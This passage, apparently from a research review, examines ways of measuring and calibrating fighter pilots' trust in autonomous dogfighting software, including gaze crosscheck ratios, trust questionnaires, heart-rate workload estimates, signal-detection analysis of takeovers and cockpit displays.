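| | Light mission task | Heavy mission task |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy flies well | 25% | 12% |
| Autonomy flies badly | 35% | 20% |

Bad flying raises the share by 10 points with a light task and 8 with a heavy one, so pilots respond to the flying in both cases. A team that tested only good flying with a light task and bad flying with a heavy one would see the share fall from 25% to 20% and wrongly conclude that pilots trusted the worse autonomy more.

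Even the full design has the problem that an aircraft flying badly may move more abruptly and let the adversary get closer, which gives the pilot more to look at. *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018) has the same problem, because one group had a simulated car that drove perfectly and the other had one that drove poorly. People in a swerving car have reason to watch the road even if they have not yet formed an opinion of the automation.

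One way round this is to show pilots good or bad flying first, then measure their gaze in a later vignette that is identical for everyone, with the same aircraft manoeuvres, adversary positions and orders to give the drones. If pilots who earlier saw bad flying still look up more, the difference must come from the pilots themselves. The cause could be general nervousness after a rough ride rather than distrust of the AI, so the team might add a group that had an equally rough ride with a human pilot in control.

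Pilots differ in how much they monitor, so each needs a personal baseline. To provide one, each pilot could also do the same mission task in the same vignettes with a trusted colleague flying. Suppose one pilot monitors for 30% of the time with the colleague flying and 36% with the autonomy, while another goes from 12% to 24%. The first monitors more in both conditions, but the second's monitoring increases more when software takes over. Comparing only the flights with the autonomy would wrongly identify the first pilot as more wary of software. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, likewise recommend designing for the individual operator and collecting several measures in real time.

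The baseline is itself imperfect because some pilots trust their colleagues less than others do. It also needs repeating during a long test, or fatigue will affect the later flights but not the baseline.

Timing can then show what prompted a look. If a pilot looks up every 8 seconds on average, at random, the chance that at least one look begins within 2 seconds of any given event is:

1 − e^(−2/8) ≈ 22%

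In 20 sudden manoeuvres, chance alone would therefore produce about four such looks. If the pilot looked up after 14 of them, the manoeuvres probably prompted most of those looks. If the pilot looked up after only about four, they were probably following a routine or had not noticed the manoeuvres.

A look straight after a violent turn is still weak evidence of distrust, since almost anyone would look. Such looks are more useful as evidence when the same manoeuvre recurs. Suppose the autonomy makes a steep but safe dive in ten vignettes, and the pilot looks up every time at first but only occasionally by the end. The pilot has probably learned that the dive is safe. If looks at everything else became rarer too, fatigue or boredom would be a better explanation. Pilots' own accounts of particular looks can help to decide between these explanations.

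### Interpreting a high or low ratio

A single ratio is most informative when it is the opposite of what a tester would expect from the pilot's workload. If a pilot keeps watching the fight while drones wait for orders, that suggests the pilot saw a need to watch, although the need may have come from the opponent and not the software. A high ratio during a quiet spell is very weak evidence of such a need, because the pilot could watch without neglecting other work.

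A low crosscheck ratio is better evidence of trust when the pilot had time to look up and chose not to, and the evidence is even stronger if the fight was risky and the pilot was free to take over. A team should therefore publish the mission workload and score with every ratio.

The ratio is more reliable as a measure of change. If a pilot doing the same mission task in the same fight looks up less after seeing the autonomy fly well and more after seeing it fly badly, a change in trust is the most likely explanation. That would justify saying the pilot's trust had risen or fallen, but not by how much. A fall in the ratio from 0.4 to 0.2 does not mean that trust has doubled, and no value of the ratio marks the point at which a pilot trusts the software.

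## Checking the measures against pilots' reports and body signals

Researchers can check takeovers and the crosscheck ratio against other evidence, such as pilots' reports and body signals. That evidence also has faults, so when a pilot's gaze and a questionnaire disagree, either could be wrong.

### What validation requires

The HRI Scale Database (2024), which reviews questionnaires for research on people and robots, includes reliability and several kinds of validity in its checklist. The same standards suit a behavioural measure. Applied to the crosscheck ratio, they might look like this:

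| Requirement | What to compare | Result that counts against the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The same pilot in the same vignette twice | 0.2 the first time and 0.6 the second, for no apparent reason |
| Convergent validity | The ratio and other measures of trust | No relationship |
| Discriminant validity | Light and heavy workload, with the autonomy flying equally well | The ratio changes as much as it does when the autonomy gets worse |
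| Sensitivity | Good and bad flying | No change, although pilots noticed the bad flying |
| Predictive validity | The ratio now and takeovers in later fights | Predictions no better than guesses |

Reliability comes first because noise weakens every other comparison. The correlation that researchers observe between two measures is roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

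If the true correlation between gaze and reported trust is 0.8, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.6.

Discriminant validity is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because trust and workload often change together. Smith and Schnell found that trust rose while workload fell during live combat manoeuvres. In a test like that, a device that measured only workload would appear to measure trust.

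To show predictive validity, the ratio has to be measured before the behaviour it predicts. A frightening fight can make a pilot look up more and take over in the same minute, so a link between the two within one vignette is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if pilots' ratios in the first five vignettes predicted who took over in the next four.

### Trust questionnaires

After each trial, Ranes and colleagues gave their aviators the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Some of its 12 items express trust and others distrust, and researchers can combine them into one score or keep two. With a combined score, a pilot who finds the software dependable but is also wary of it may get the same middling total as a pilot with no strong opinion. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy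 (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, revisited the checklist with the split between trust and distrust in mind.

On another common form, Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, people estimate what percentage of the time a system is dependable, predictable and so on. These estimates are easy to understand, but they are closer to judgements of performance than to trust. A pilot could believe the autonomy is dependable 90% of the time and still refuse to risk the other 10%. The items also overlap. When Scielzo and Lin used 12 of them in their F-16 simulator, the positively worded items correlated with one another at 0.41 to 0.98, and a single combined score captured 72% of the variation in the answers.

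Other forms divide trust differently. A nine-item form separates understanding of a system from its performance, and a 16-item form separates trust in performance from trust in morals. A six-item form measures people's general propensity to trust automation before they encounter the system. On a five-point propensity scale, Scielzo and Lin's military pilots averaged 3.96 and their other participants 3.58, so a test team can't assume that students or office staff are good substitutes for pilots. The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

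Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, argue that many questionnaires have little connection to theories of trust, have not been shown to agree with other measures, or are hard to use during an experiment. Most record what people believe about a machine, while behaviour also depends on what they intend to do and how much risk they see. Researchers also collect questionnaire answers and behavioural data at different times. Hartzler and colleagues therefore expect the two to correlate poorly even when both are sound. The argument is reasonable, but it makes a behavioural measure hard to disprove, since its supporters can blame any disagreement on the questionnaire.

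Existing self-report forms may also not suit a pilot working with an autonomous aircraft. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) notes that they were designed to measure trust in either human colleagues or ordinary automation. *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness* tested a purpose-written scale in live dogfights and recommends this approach, though a new scale also needs validating.

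### Asking during the mission

Hartzler and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem with a running score, the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS). Their 28 participants, five of whom had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators, directed simulated drones to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies. Software recommended flight paths, which alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Participants rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 by pressing one key to raise the score, another to lower it and a third to keep it the same. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each rating, but many participants ignored it and a researcher had to remind them aloud.

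The team compared these ratings with what participants did. They took accepting a recommendation unread as a sign of high trust, reading it first as a sign of moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. The relationship between ratings and behaviour was highly statistically significant but weak. The published figures give a Cramér's V of about 0.17, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

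Part of the reason is that participants had time to check the recommendations, so they read 81% of the 841 sets before deciding. They accepted a set unread, the clearest sign of trust, only 23 times. Hartzler and colleagues suggest giving people more to do next time so that checking takes time from other tasks, but not so much that they accept everything out of desperation.

The running score responded slightly to the quality of the advice. During the first three minutes of a mission, participants averaged 2.98 with good recommendations and 2.66 with poor ones. The score did not differ between missions with four drones and missions with eight, but this is only weak evidence that it reflected more than workload. Participants reported only a little more effort with eight drones, so the missions may not have differed enough in workload to test this.

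Scielzo and Lin found a much larger response in the F-16 simulator. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions they classed as having a good system and 2.37 in the two they classed as having a bad one. Each pair had one busy mission and one quiet one, so workload is unlikely to explain the gap. However, their participants received messages about whether they had identified each target correctly, whereas pilots in a dogfight get no such feedback until someone is shot down. The version of the trust score used in this comparison also gave extra weight to ratings entered close to those messages.

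The running score also correlated at 0.59 with the questionnaire participants filled in after each mission. This is fairly good agreement, but some of it must come from the large difference between good and bad missions, which would move any two measures of trust in the same direction. The correlation doesn't show that the score can track smaller changes within a mission.

### Replaying the fight

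Another approach is to ask pilots about particular moments after the flight. It borrows from the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers freeze a simulation and question the operator about what is going on. Researchers can't freeze a real dogfight, and a pilot in the middle of one may be too busy to think aloud, so one group studying trust in air combat recorded the flights. They replayed the video to each pilot, paused it at events they had chosen beforehand, and asked what the pilot had been thinking at the time.

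The researchers then sorted the answers, along with behaviour visible in the video, using a codebook. They based it on Schaefer's scale and on the factors that Hoff and Bashir had identified. Several of its 13 categories cover exactly the cases that takeover counts and gaze records confuse:

- **Paddle** and **thinking about paddling** separate pilots who took over from those who only considered it.
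- **Forced reliance** presumably covers pilots who left the autonomy in control because they had no practical alternative.
- **Looking at the autonomy for a reason other than lack of trust** catches looks that would wrongly raise the crosscheck ratio.
- **Uncomfortable or feeling sick** catches another cause of looking outside.

The remaining categories include surprise, predictability, perceived risk and the type of error.

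Suppose a pilot looks up in 40 of the frozen moments and gives a reason other than distrust for 25 of them. A high ratio for that pilot would be poor evidence of low trust. If most other pilots had looked up out of worry, the team could check whether the ratio agreed better with reported trust after excluding looks made for other reasons.

Choosing the events in advance stops researchers from picking only the moments that support their theory, but they may miss doubts that nothing in the flight would have led them to expect. Memory is a bigger problem, as it is with questionnaires. A pilot who felt vaguely uneasy ten seconds before the aircraft was shot down may later describe that feeling as a firm intention to take over. Replaying the fights in a mixed order and stopping each one before its outcome might help a little.

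The codes are also only useful if different people would assign them in the same way. The researchers calculated this inter-rater reliability, although their abstract gives no figures. Simple percentages can be deceptive here. Suppose two coders judge whether a pilot was thinking about paddling at 100 frozen moments. They both answer yes for 10 and no for 80, and disagree about the other 10, with each coder answering yes to half of those. They agree 90% of the time. But each answers yes to 15% of the moments, so chance alone would produce agreement on:

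(0.15 × 0.15) + (0.85 × 0.85) = 74.5%

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

This is respectable but much less impressive than 90%. The problem is worst for rare categories. In a test with few takeovers, "thinking about paddling" may be both rare and the most interesting category.

### When reported trust does not predict use

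Ranes and colleagues provide the clearest case of reports and behaviour disagreeing. Over four trials, two at 70% reliability and two at 90%, the computer logged when their 17 aviators switched the automation on unprompted, when they switched it on after a prompt, and how long they left it on. A prompt appeared when an aviator's performance on a task dropped too far.

The researchers then tested whether either of two questionnaires predicted these behaviours. A p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong if none really existed, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05:

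| Behaviour | Propensity to trust automation | Trust reported after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it on unprompted | p = 0.74 | p = 0.99 |
| Switching it on after a prompt | p = 0.72 | p = 0.39 |
| Time left on | p > 0.48 | p > 0.48 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other, but the agreement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Aviators' behavior depended more on the task. They handed over fuel management unprompted in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but the radio task in only 25 and gauge monitoring in 24. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

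Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap" and conclude that research should move beyond questionnaires. The questionnaire itself may be to blame, because aviators gave one set of answers for a whole trial, which covered four automated tasks. Someone who trusted the fuel automation but not the radio automation could not report the difference, and an average of the two would not predict how they behaved with either.

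The same numbers can equally be read as evidence against using the behaviour to measure trust. Fuel management and tracking need constant attention, so handing them over brings more relief. Using the automation also worked, with task scores about one point higher for each additional 10% of time it was on. A pilot with only moderate trust would have had good reason to use it, particularly since mistakes had no consequences. If the amount of use depends on the task and workload rather than on reported trust, it lacks discriminant validity as a measure of trust.

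This second reading explains more of the results, because it accounts for both the differences between tasks and the lack of a link to the questionnaires. Choosing between the two readings would be easier if Ranes and colleagues had reported whether trust ratings fell with the less reliable automation. Use of the automation did not change. If the ratings had fallen, the questionnaire would have been the more sensitive measure, and the recommendation to rely on behaviour would look like a mistake.

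The result may not apply to a fighter. Highland and colleagues found that questionnaires supported their behavioural indicators in live flight, where pilots had more reason to act on their opinion of the software.

### Estimating workload from the heartbeat

If workload can be mistaken for trust, a test team needs to estimate workload separately. An electrocardiogram can help do this without interrupting the pilot. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, which peaks sharply at each beat, and software measures the time between peaks. Mental effort tends to raise the heart rate and make these intervals more even.

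One common measure of that evenness is the root mean square of successive differences. Each interval is subtracted from the next, and the differences are squared, averaged and square-rooted. Suppose a pilot at rest has intervals of 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The differences are 40, −50 and 40, so:

√((1,600 + 2,500 + 1,600) / 3) ≈ 44 milliseconds

During a hard task the intervals might be 700, 710, 695 and 705, which gives about 12 milliseconds, while the heart rate rises from 74 to 85 beats a minute. Real software needs many more beats, so the estimate always lags behind the fight by some seconds.

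Heart readings differ from person to person, so these numbers mean little until the team has recorded the same pilot at known levels of work. If this pilot's value is 44 milliseconds at rest and 12 milliseconds during the hardest practice task, a reading of 28 milliseconds is halfway between them. A practical system would combine several heartbeat features in much the same way.

Anything else that affects the heart can distort the estimate. In a hard turn, the heart has to work against g-forces to get blood to the brain, and pilots tense their legs and abdomen to help. Fear, heat and talking on the radio also affect it. A pilot could therefore appear overloaded even when the autonomy flew the turn perfectly and the drones needed no attention. Calibrating the estimate while a colleague flies similar turns would remove some of this error.

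Crowell, Chhan and colleagues found that heart rate, heart-rate variability and pupil size were among the body signals that correlated with trust when soldiers carried out missions in a combat-vehicle simulator. These signals also commonly change with effort and arousal, so researchers need to check that the correlations remain after controlling for workload. Testing many signals also raises the risk of false positives. If a team tests 20 independent signals at the 5% level and none is related to trust, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant correlation.

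Scielzo and Lin compared pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds before or after a message about a target with their heart rates at other times. The difference was significant at the 1% level but was only about 0.07 standard deviations, so the two sets of readings almost completely overlapped. With thousands of readings, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Half of each one-minute window also came before the message appeared, when the pilot could not yet have been reacting to it.

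### Predicting trust from gaze

A machine-learning model could in principle combine weak signals into a running estimate of trust. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, using the eye-tracking data from the tornado experiment. They excluded six people whose trust ratings hardly varied, leaving 22. A system for real cockpits would have to work for such people too.

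For every trust rating, the team made a map of where the participant had looked in the previous 30 seconds. They reduced each map to 20 numbers that captured its main patterns, then trained models to sort the ratings into low and high trust. They split the ratings at each participant's median, so that someone who habitually gave low scores would not count as distrustful throughout.

The maps showed that people's gaze was more scattered before low trust ratings, which fits the idea that they were checking more of the display. But gaze before an accepted recommendation only partly resembled gaze before a high rating, so even within one experiment, the reported and behavioural signs of trust did not have the same gaze pattern.

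Gibbs and colleagues' best model classified trust from gaze correctly 76% of the time. It caught every low-trust rating (a recall of 1.00), and 76% of its low-trust predictions were correct (a precision of 0.76). If 76% of the ratings were low, a model that used no gaze data and always predicted low trust would get exactly the same scores. These results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that classifying trust from gaze is viable.

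The other models did little better. Two tied for the highest precision, 0.77, but identified at most about one in six high-trust ratings. Their accuracy was 72% and 73%, lower than if they had labelled every rating "low trust". A cockpit system built on any of these models would nearly always classify a pilot's trust as low.

Gibbs and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant on 80% of that person's data and tested it on the other 20%. They also tried a model meant to work across people, which they say did not perform well. The 76% therefore doesn't measure how well the method would work for a new pilot, who would first have to fly for a while and supply trust ratings to train a model. The test may be too easy even for a pilot whose data was used in training. If neighbouring moments from one mission end up on both sides of the split, a model can do well by using patterns specific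 to that mission.

A stricter test would train the model on all pilots but one, predict the remaining pilot's trust, and repeat this for every pilot. It would then compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Gibbs and colleagues mention an earlier model that classified trust from brain activity with 94% accuracy, and another that reached 71% using brain activity and skin conductance. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was and whether the models were tested on people whose data they had been trained on.

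Neither Hartzler and colleagues nor Scielzo and Lin built a predictive model, although Scielzo and Lin describe the 2024 model as accurate. Their own experiment tested the running trust score in a fighter cockpit, and that score would supply the values a future model has to learn to predict.

### How much nine pilots can show

Most of these studies are small, and that limits what any correlation in them can mean. For *n* people, a correlation *r* is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds:

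*r* = *t* / √(*n* − 2 + *t*²)

Here *t* is the cut-off from the standard *t*-distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. For nine pilots it is 2.365, which gives 2.365 / √(7 + 5.59), or about 0.67. The same calculation for the other studies, using one pair of scores for each person, gives:

| People | Study | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Highland and colleagues | 0.67 |
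| 13 | The drone experiment in PsyPost | 0.55 |
| 17 | Ranes and colleagues | 0.48 |
| 22 | Gibbs and colleagues | 0.42 |
| 28 | Hartzler and colleagues; Scielzo and Lin | 0.37 |

If the true correlation between the crosscheck ratio and reported trust were 0.5, the ratio would be quite useful, but a study of nine pilots would have only about a one-in-four chance of producing a significant result. With nine pilots, a correlation must be at least 0.67 to be significant, so a significant result would exaggerate how well the ratio works.

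Counting flights instead of pilots does not solve this problem, because flights by the same pilot are not independent. Nine pilots who each fly nine vignettes produce 81 pairs of scores, and if those pairs were independent, a correlation of just 0.22 would be significant. But if one pilot habitually looks outside and also happens to give low ratings, that coincidence appears in the data nine times.

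The cost depends on how much of the variation comes from lasting differences between pilots. If that share is *a* for the ratio and *b* for reported trust, and each pilot flies nine vignettes, the 81 pairs are worth roughly:

81 / (1 + 8*ab*)

With both shares at 0.7, this comes to about 16 independent pairs, and the correlation would need to reach about 0.5. Scielzo and Lin's correlation of 0.59 has a related problem, because it uses 82 missions from 28 people. Its 95% interval would be 0.43 to 0.72 if the missions were independent, and 0.28 to 0.79 if they added no information beyond the 28 people. The relationship is probably real either way, but its strength is much less certain than it would be with 82 independent missions. Hartzler and colleagues' test of 749 responses from 28 people has the same weakness.

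Researchers can instead compare each pilot's vignettes with one another by subtracting the pilot's average from that pilot's scores before calculating the correlation. They can then subtract each vignette's average, which removes the effect of a fight that made all the pilots look up more and feel uneasy. With all 81 flights complete, a correlation of about 0.24 between the adjusted scores would be significant. It would show that when pilots look up more than usual for them and for that fight, they also tend to report less trust than usual.

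## Judging whether a pilot's trust is warranted

Suppose a pilot takes over in 5 of 20 fights. If those were the five that the autonomy was about to lose, the pilot made no mistakes. If the autonomy was winning those five and went on to lose five others, the pilot made ten mistakes. The takeover count is the same either way, so testers can tell good judgement from bad only by comparing the takeovers with how well the autonomy was doing. Corridor Business Journal similarly described the goal of ACE as learning whether pilots trust the AI or take over "when appropriate".

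Asking pilots whether they trust the autonomy the right amount cannot replace independent evidence of how well it performs. A pilot who trusted a poorly performing system too much would presumably say that the trust was well placed. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* used users' judgments of their own calibration because it had no measure of system performance, and it acknowledges that a direct assessment needs such evidence.

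### Comparing the pilot with the autonomy

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada judge trust by whether it leads a person to make the right choice between the automation and working by hand. Their test uses four probabilities. In a dogfight, these would be chances of winning from the current position:

- ***P*(auto)** is the autonomy's real chance.
- ***P*(trust)** is the pilot's estimate of the autonomy's chance.
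- ***P*(man)** is the pilot's real chance when flying by hand.
- ***P*(self)** is the pilot's estimate of that chance, or self-confidence.

A pilot overtrusts the autonomy by rating it above themselves when it is actually worse:

*P*(trust) > *P*(self) and *P*(man) > *P*(auto)

A pilot undertrusts it by rating it below themselves when it is actually better:

*P*(trust) < *P*(self) and *P*(man) < *P*(auto)

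Suppose a pilot thinks the autonomy has an 80% chance of winning and that they would have a 60% chance flying by hand, so they leave it in control. This is overtrust if the real chances are 50% for the autonomy and 70% for the pilot. Another pilot estimates the chances at 50% for the autonomy and 70% for themselves, and takes over. This is undertrust if the real chances are 80% for the autonomy and 60% for the pilot.

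The test identifies bad decisions, and a pilot can make a good decision from a bad estimate. A pilot who thinks the autonomy has a 95% chance of winning when it really has 75% is too optimistic, but still passes the test if they know they would win only 60% of the time by hand. The test can also misidentify which estimate was wrong. Suppose a pilot correctly gives the autonomy a 70% chance but expects to win 80% of the time by hand, when the true figure is 60%. The pilot takes over, and the test classes this as undertrust, although the pilot's mistake was overconfidence in their own flying.

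Taylor's version for SoarTech would miss that last case because it leaves out self-confidence. It would compare the pilot's trust of 70% with their real ability of 60% and predict that they would leave the autonomy in control.

In the original version, Okamura and Yamada infer whether a person's trust or self-confidence is greater from what the person does, so neither has to be measured. This works only if people choose the option they think is more likely to succeed, and a pilot with drones to manage may have other reasons to leave the autonomy in control. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying *P*(man) by a factor γ, which is below 1 when the person would prefer not to do the task by hand.

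Suppose a pilot could win 75% of the time by hand, compared with 70% for the autonomy. On those figures alone, leaving the autonomy in control looks like overtrust. But if flying by hand means abandoning the drones, and the team sets γ at 0.8, the pilot's figure falls to 60% and leaving the autonomy in control looks right. The same is true for any γ below about 0.93. The team therefore needs to decide how much the larger battle matters before it sees what the pilots did.

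### Telling good takeovers from bad ones

The test applies to one decision at a time. Researchers can summarise many decisions with signal detection theory, which describes how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. For a pilot, the signal is a moment when the pilot should take over from the autonomy.

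Two invented pilots each face 100 such decisions, 20 in dangerous moments and 80 in safe ones:

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers in 20 dangerous moments | 15 (75%) | 5 (25%) |
| Takeovers in 80 safe moments | 10 (12.5%) | 20 (25%) |
| Total takeovers | 25 | 25 |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.8 | 0 |

A takeover in a dangerous moment is a hit, and one in a safe moment is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the difference between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

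*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

For pilot A, *d*′ is 0.67 − (−1.15), or about 1.8. For pilot B, the rates are equal, so *d*′ is zero. Pilot B takes control a quarter of the time whatever the autonomy is doing, which is no better than choosing the moments at random.

Even with 100 decisions, these values are uncertain. Assuming the decisions are independent, the approximate 95% interval is 1.1 to 2.5 for pilot A and −0.7 to 0.7 for pilot B. A pilot who takes over in all 20 dangerous moments would have infinite sensitivity, so perfect scores need an adjustment, as in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017). A common adjustment adds 0.5 to each takeover count and 1 to each total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

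Sensitivity does not depend on how willing the pilot is to take over. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which models a person working with an automated weapon system, treats that willingness separately, as the response criterion. Suppose pilot C takes over in 18 of the 20 dangerous moments and 24 of the 80 safe ones. Pilot C then has 42 takeovers, far more than pilot A's 25, but *d*′ is again about 1.8. Pilot C is as good as pilot A at recognising trouble but acts on weaker suspicions.

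Which pilot is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Pilot C misses three fewer dangerous moments than pilot A but makes 14 more needless takeovers, so pilot C is better if a missed danger does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a needless takeover. In a real dogfight it probably does, since the aircraft may be lost, although a needless takeover could also be serious if the pilot abandons several drones at a critical moment. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) assessed drivers' takeover decisions by how much they gained as well as by whether they were correct, and varied the time available from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Both methods would suit a dogfight, because a correct decision gains nothing there if it is made too late.

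A situation should be labelled "dangerous" only if the pilot would do better than the autonomy, which is the second half of Okamura and Yamada's test for overtrust. If an opponent is close behind and the aircraft would probably lose whether the autonomy or the pilot flew it, taking over does not help.

### What would have happened without the takeover

The labels are much harder to assign than to define, because a takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the autonomy would have done next. If the pilot pulls out of a dive at 2,000 feet, nobody knows whether the software would have pulled out at 1,500 feet.

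One approach is to have someone judge afterwards whether each takeover was justified. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) studied remotely driven cars in Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. It counted only the 183 interventions in which a remote driver's mistake justified the safety driver stepping in, about one every 78 kilometres. This rate is a sensible measure of how often remote drivers make serious mistakes, but it doesn't measure how well safety drivers judged when to step in, because it leaves out needless interventions and the mistakes safety drivers missed.

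A reviewer who knows how the fight ended may also judge the pilot's decision by the result, but the label has to depend on the chances of winning at the time of the decision. If the autonomy had a 90% chance and the pilot's own chance was lower, the pilot was right to leave it in control, even if it lost.

Simulation can estimate those chances. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of the few seconds after a test driver took over, run to see whether the car would have had a collision or near miss if the software had kept driving. The simulations were more realistic than invented scenarios because they started from the real behaviour of the car and everyone around it. But Waymo called the results "informative, but not definitive", partly because it is hard to simulate how other people would have responded.

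That problem is worse in a dogfight, where the opponent responds to what the aircraft does. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) avoids it by working entirely in a driving simulator, which can rerun a situation with one car behaving differently and everything else repeated exactly. The other vehicle in its simulations follows a fixed script. A scripted fighter would keep turning towards where its target had been, so a dogfight simulation needs an opponent that reacts, and the outcome then varies from one run to the next.

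Suppose engineers restart the fight 100 times from the moment of a takeover and the autonomy wins 38 times. Its chance of winning was probably between 28% and 48%. The engineers must then estimate the pilot's chance from the same position, ideally by having several pilots of similar skill fly it by hand in a simulator. If those pilots win half the time, the takeover was probably right, but by a narrow margin. The engineers can reasonably leave out moments when the two chances are too close to tell apart, provided they report how many they excluded.

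Errors in the labels make pilots look less perceptive. If the simulation overrates the autonomy's performance and wrongly marks as safe five of the dangerous moments in which pilot A took over, pilot A's *d*′ falls from 1.8 to about 1.4. These errors are particularly likely after takeovers, because the team has to simulate what would have happened if the pilot had left the autonomy in control, whereas it can see what happened when the pilot did.

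### How much watching is enough

Pilots can also monitor the autonomy too little or too much. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* explains that people who overtrust a machine leave it unsupervised for too long, while those who undertrust it spend time supervising it that they need for other tasks. The right amount of monitoring depends on how often the autonomy gets into trouble, how serious the consequences are and how long the pilot has to react.

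A simple model shows how these combine. Suppose problems arise at random at a rate of λ per second, and each becomes impossible to fix after *R* seconds. An unfixed problem costs *L* points and each look costs *c* points of mission work. A pilot who looks up every *R* seconds catches every problem in time, and looking more often gains nothing. Looking up at that interval is worthwhile if:

λ × *R* × *L* > *c*

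The left side is the expected loss from problems that arise between one look and the next. If it is smaller than the loss from taking one look, the pilot does better not to look at all. An intermediate amount of monitoring is never best in the model, because every problem in it allows exactly the same time to react. In a real fight that time varies, so the best amount of monitoring would change more gradually.

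Suppose the autonomy gets into trouble once every 300 seconds on average, and the pilot has 6 seconds to react. A failure loses 100 points, and each look loses half a point. The expected loss from going 6 seconds without looking is 2 points, which is more than a look loses, so the pilot should look up every 6 seconds. If each look lasts a second, this takes about 17% of the time. With software that gets into trouble a tenth as often, the expected loss falls to 0.2 points and the looks are no longer worthwhile. A pilot who kept looking up every 6 seconds would then be watching too much, even though the crosscheck ratio would be the same as before.

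Shortening the time a pilot has to react can first raise and then lower how often the pilot should look. If the pilot of the original aircraft has only 3 seconds to react, the expected loss is 1 point, and the pilot should look twice as often. If the time falls to 1 second, the expected loss is only a third of a point, and the pilot should stop looking, because catching problems would mean watching the fight continuously and doing none of the mission work. A low crosscheck ratio in a very fast fight may therefore be sensible even when the autonomy is unreliable.

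The model also assumes that the pilot knows the failure rate. Pilots learn it partly by watching, so a pilot who never looks up will not discover that the software has become worse. Okamura and Yamada describe a similar problem, in which people need new evidence to correct their trust but will not get it until they change what they are doing. Some looks are worthwhile because the pilot learns from them, even if they rarely catch a problem.

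### SoarTech's displays

If the trust is wrong, a cockpit display might correct it by showing the pilot how well the autonomy is doing. SoarTech designed its display after interviewing pilots, who cared about safety, performance, the state of the fight and how each was changing. As Taylor explained in 2022, the headset overlaid three cues on the usual altitude and speed:

- A **situation indicator** showed whether the autonomy considered itself on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way the fight was moving.
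- A **win estimate**, labelled W30, gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Separate software calculated it from the autonomy's past performance in similar situations.
- A **manoeuvre indicator** showed the direction and strength of the next turn a few seconds ahead, with tones and a spoken warning if the g-forces would be high.

Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted it to appear only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The win estimate was difficult to calculate, and SoarTech concluded that it would be useful only if it was reliable. Taylor thought the estimate would probably need to combine the autonomy's assessment of itself with an outside one. The displays also depended on data from dogfighting programs written by different companies, and these data were not all equivalent. These early findings are pilots' opinions of the displays, so they don't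 show whether anyone's trust became more accurate.

The win estimate would be the easiest cue to check. When it shows 75%, the autonomy should win about three-quarters of the time. But even a perfect estimate gives the pilot only *P*(auto), so an overconfident pilot could read the display correctly and still make the wrong choice. The estimate is also likely to be least accurate in unusual fights, where past performance is limited and the pilot most needs help.

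Some experimental evidence supports the pilots who wanted a cue only when they were in trouble. Okamura and Yamada had people fly a simulated drone along a road and inspect it for potholes, either by hand or with the drone's automatic inspection. The automation was 90% accurate in good weather but only 50% accurate in a storm, and an on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout. People who inspected by hand during the storm were right at least 86% of the time, so those using the automation should have switched to manual inspection.

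Participants given no other cue inspected by hand 15% of the time in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another group saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" when the software detected overtrust, and their rate of inspection by hand rose from 17% to 63%. A red warning sign, a falling tone and a cartoon face had smaller effects, with rates of 37% to 42% in the storm.

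The message may have worked because people did as it suggested, without changing their opinion of the automation. Its wording supports this explanation because it comments directly on their choice. It is also unclear whether the message made inspections more accurate. In the storm, the group that saw it was right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the group with no cue, but accuracy did not differ reliably across the five groups. The results also exclude 78 of the 194 people who began, mostly because they flew the drone too far off course to finish in time.

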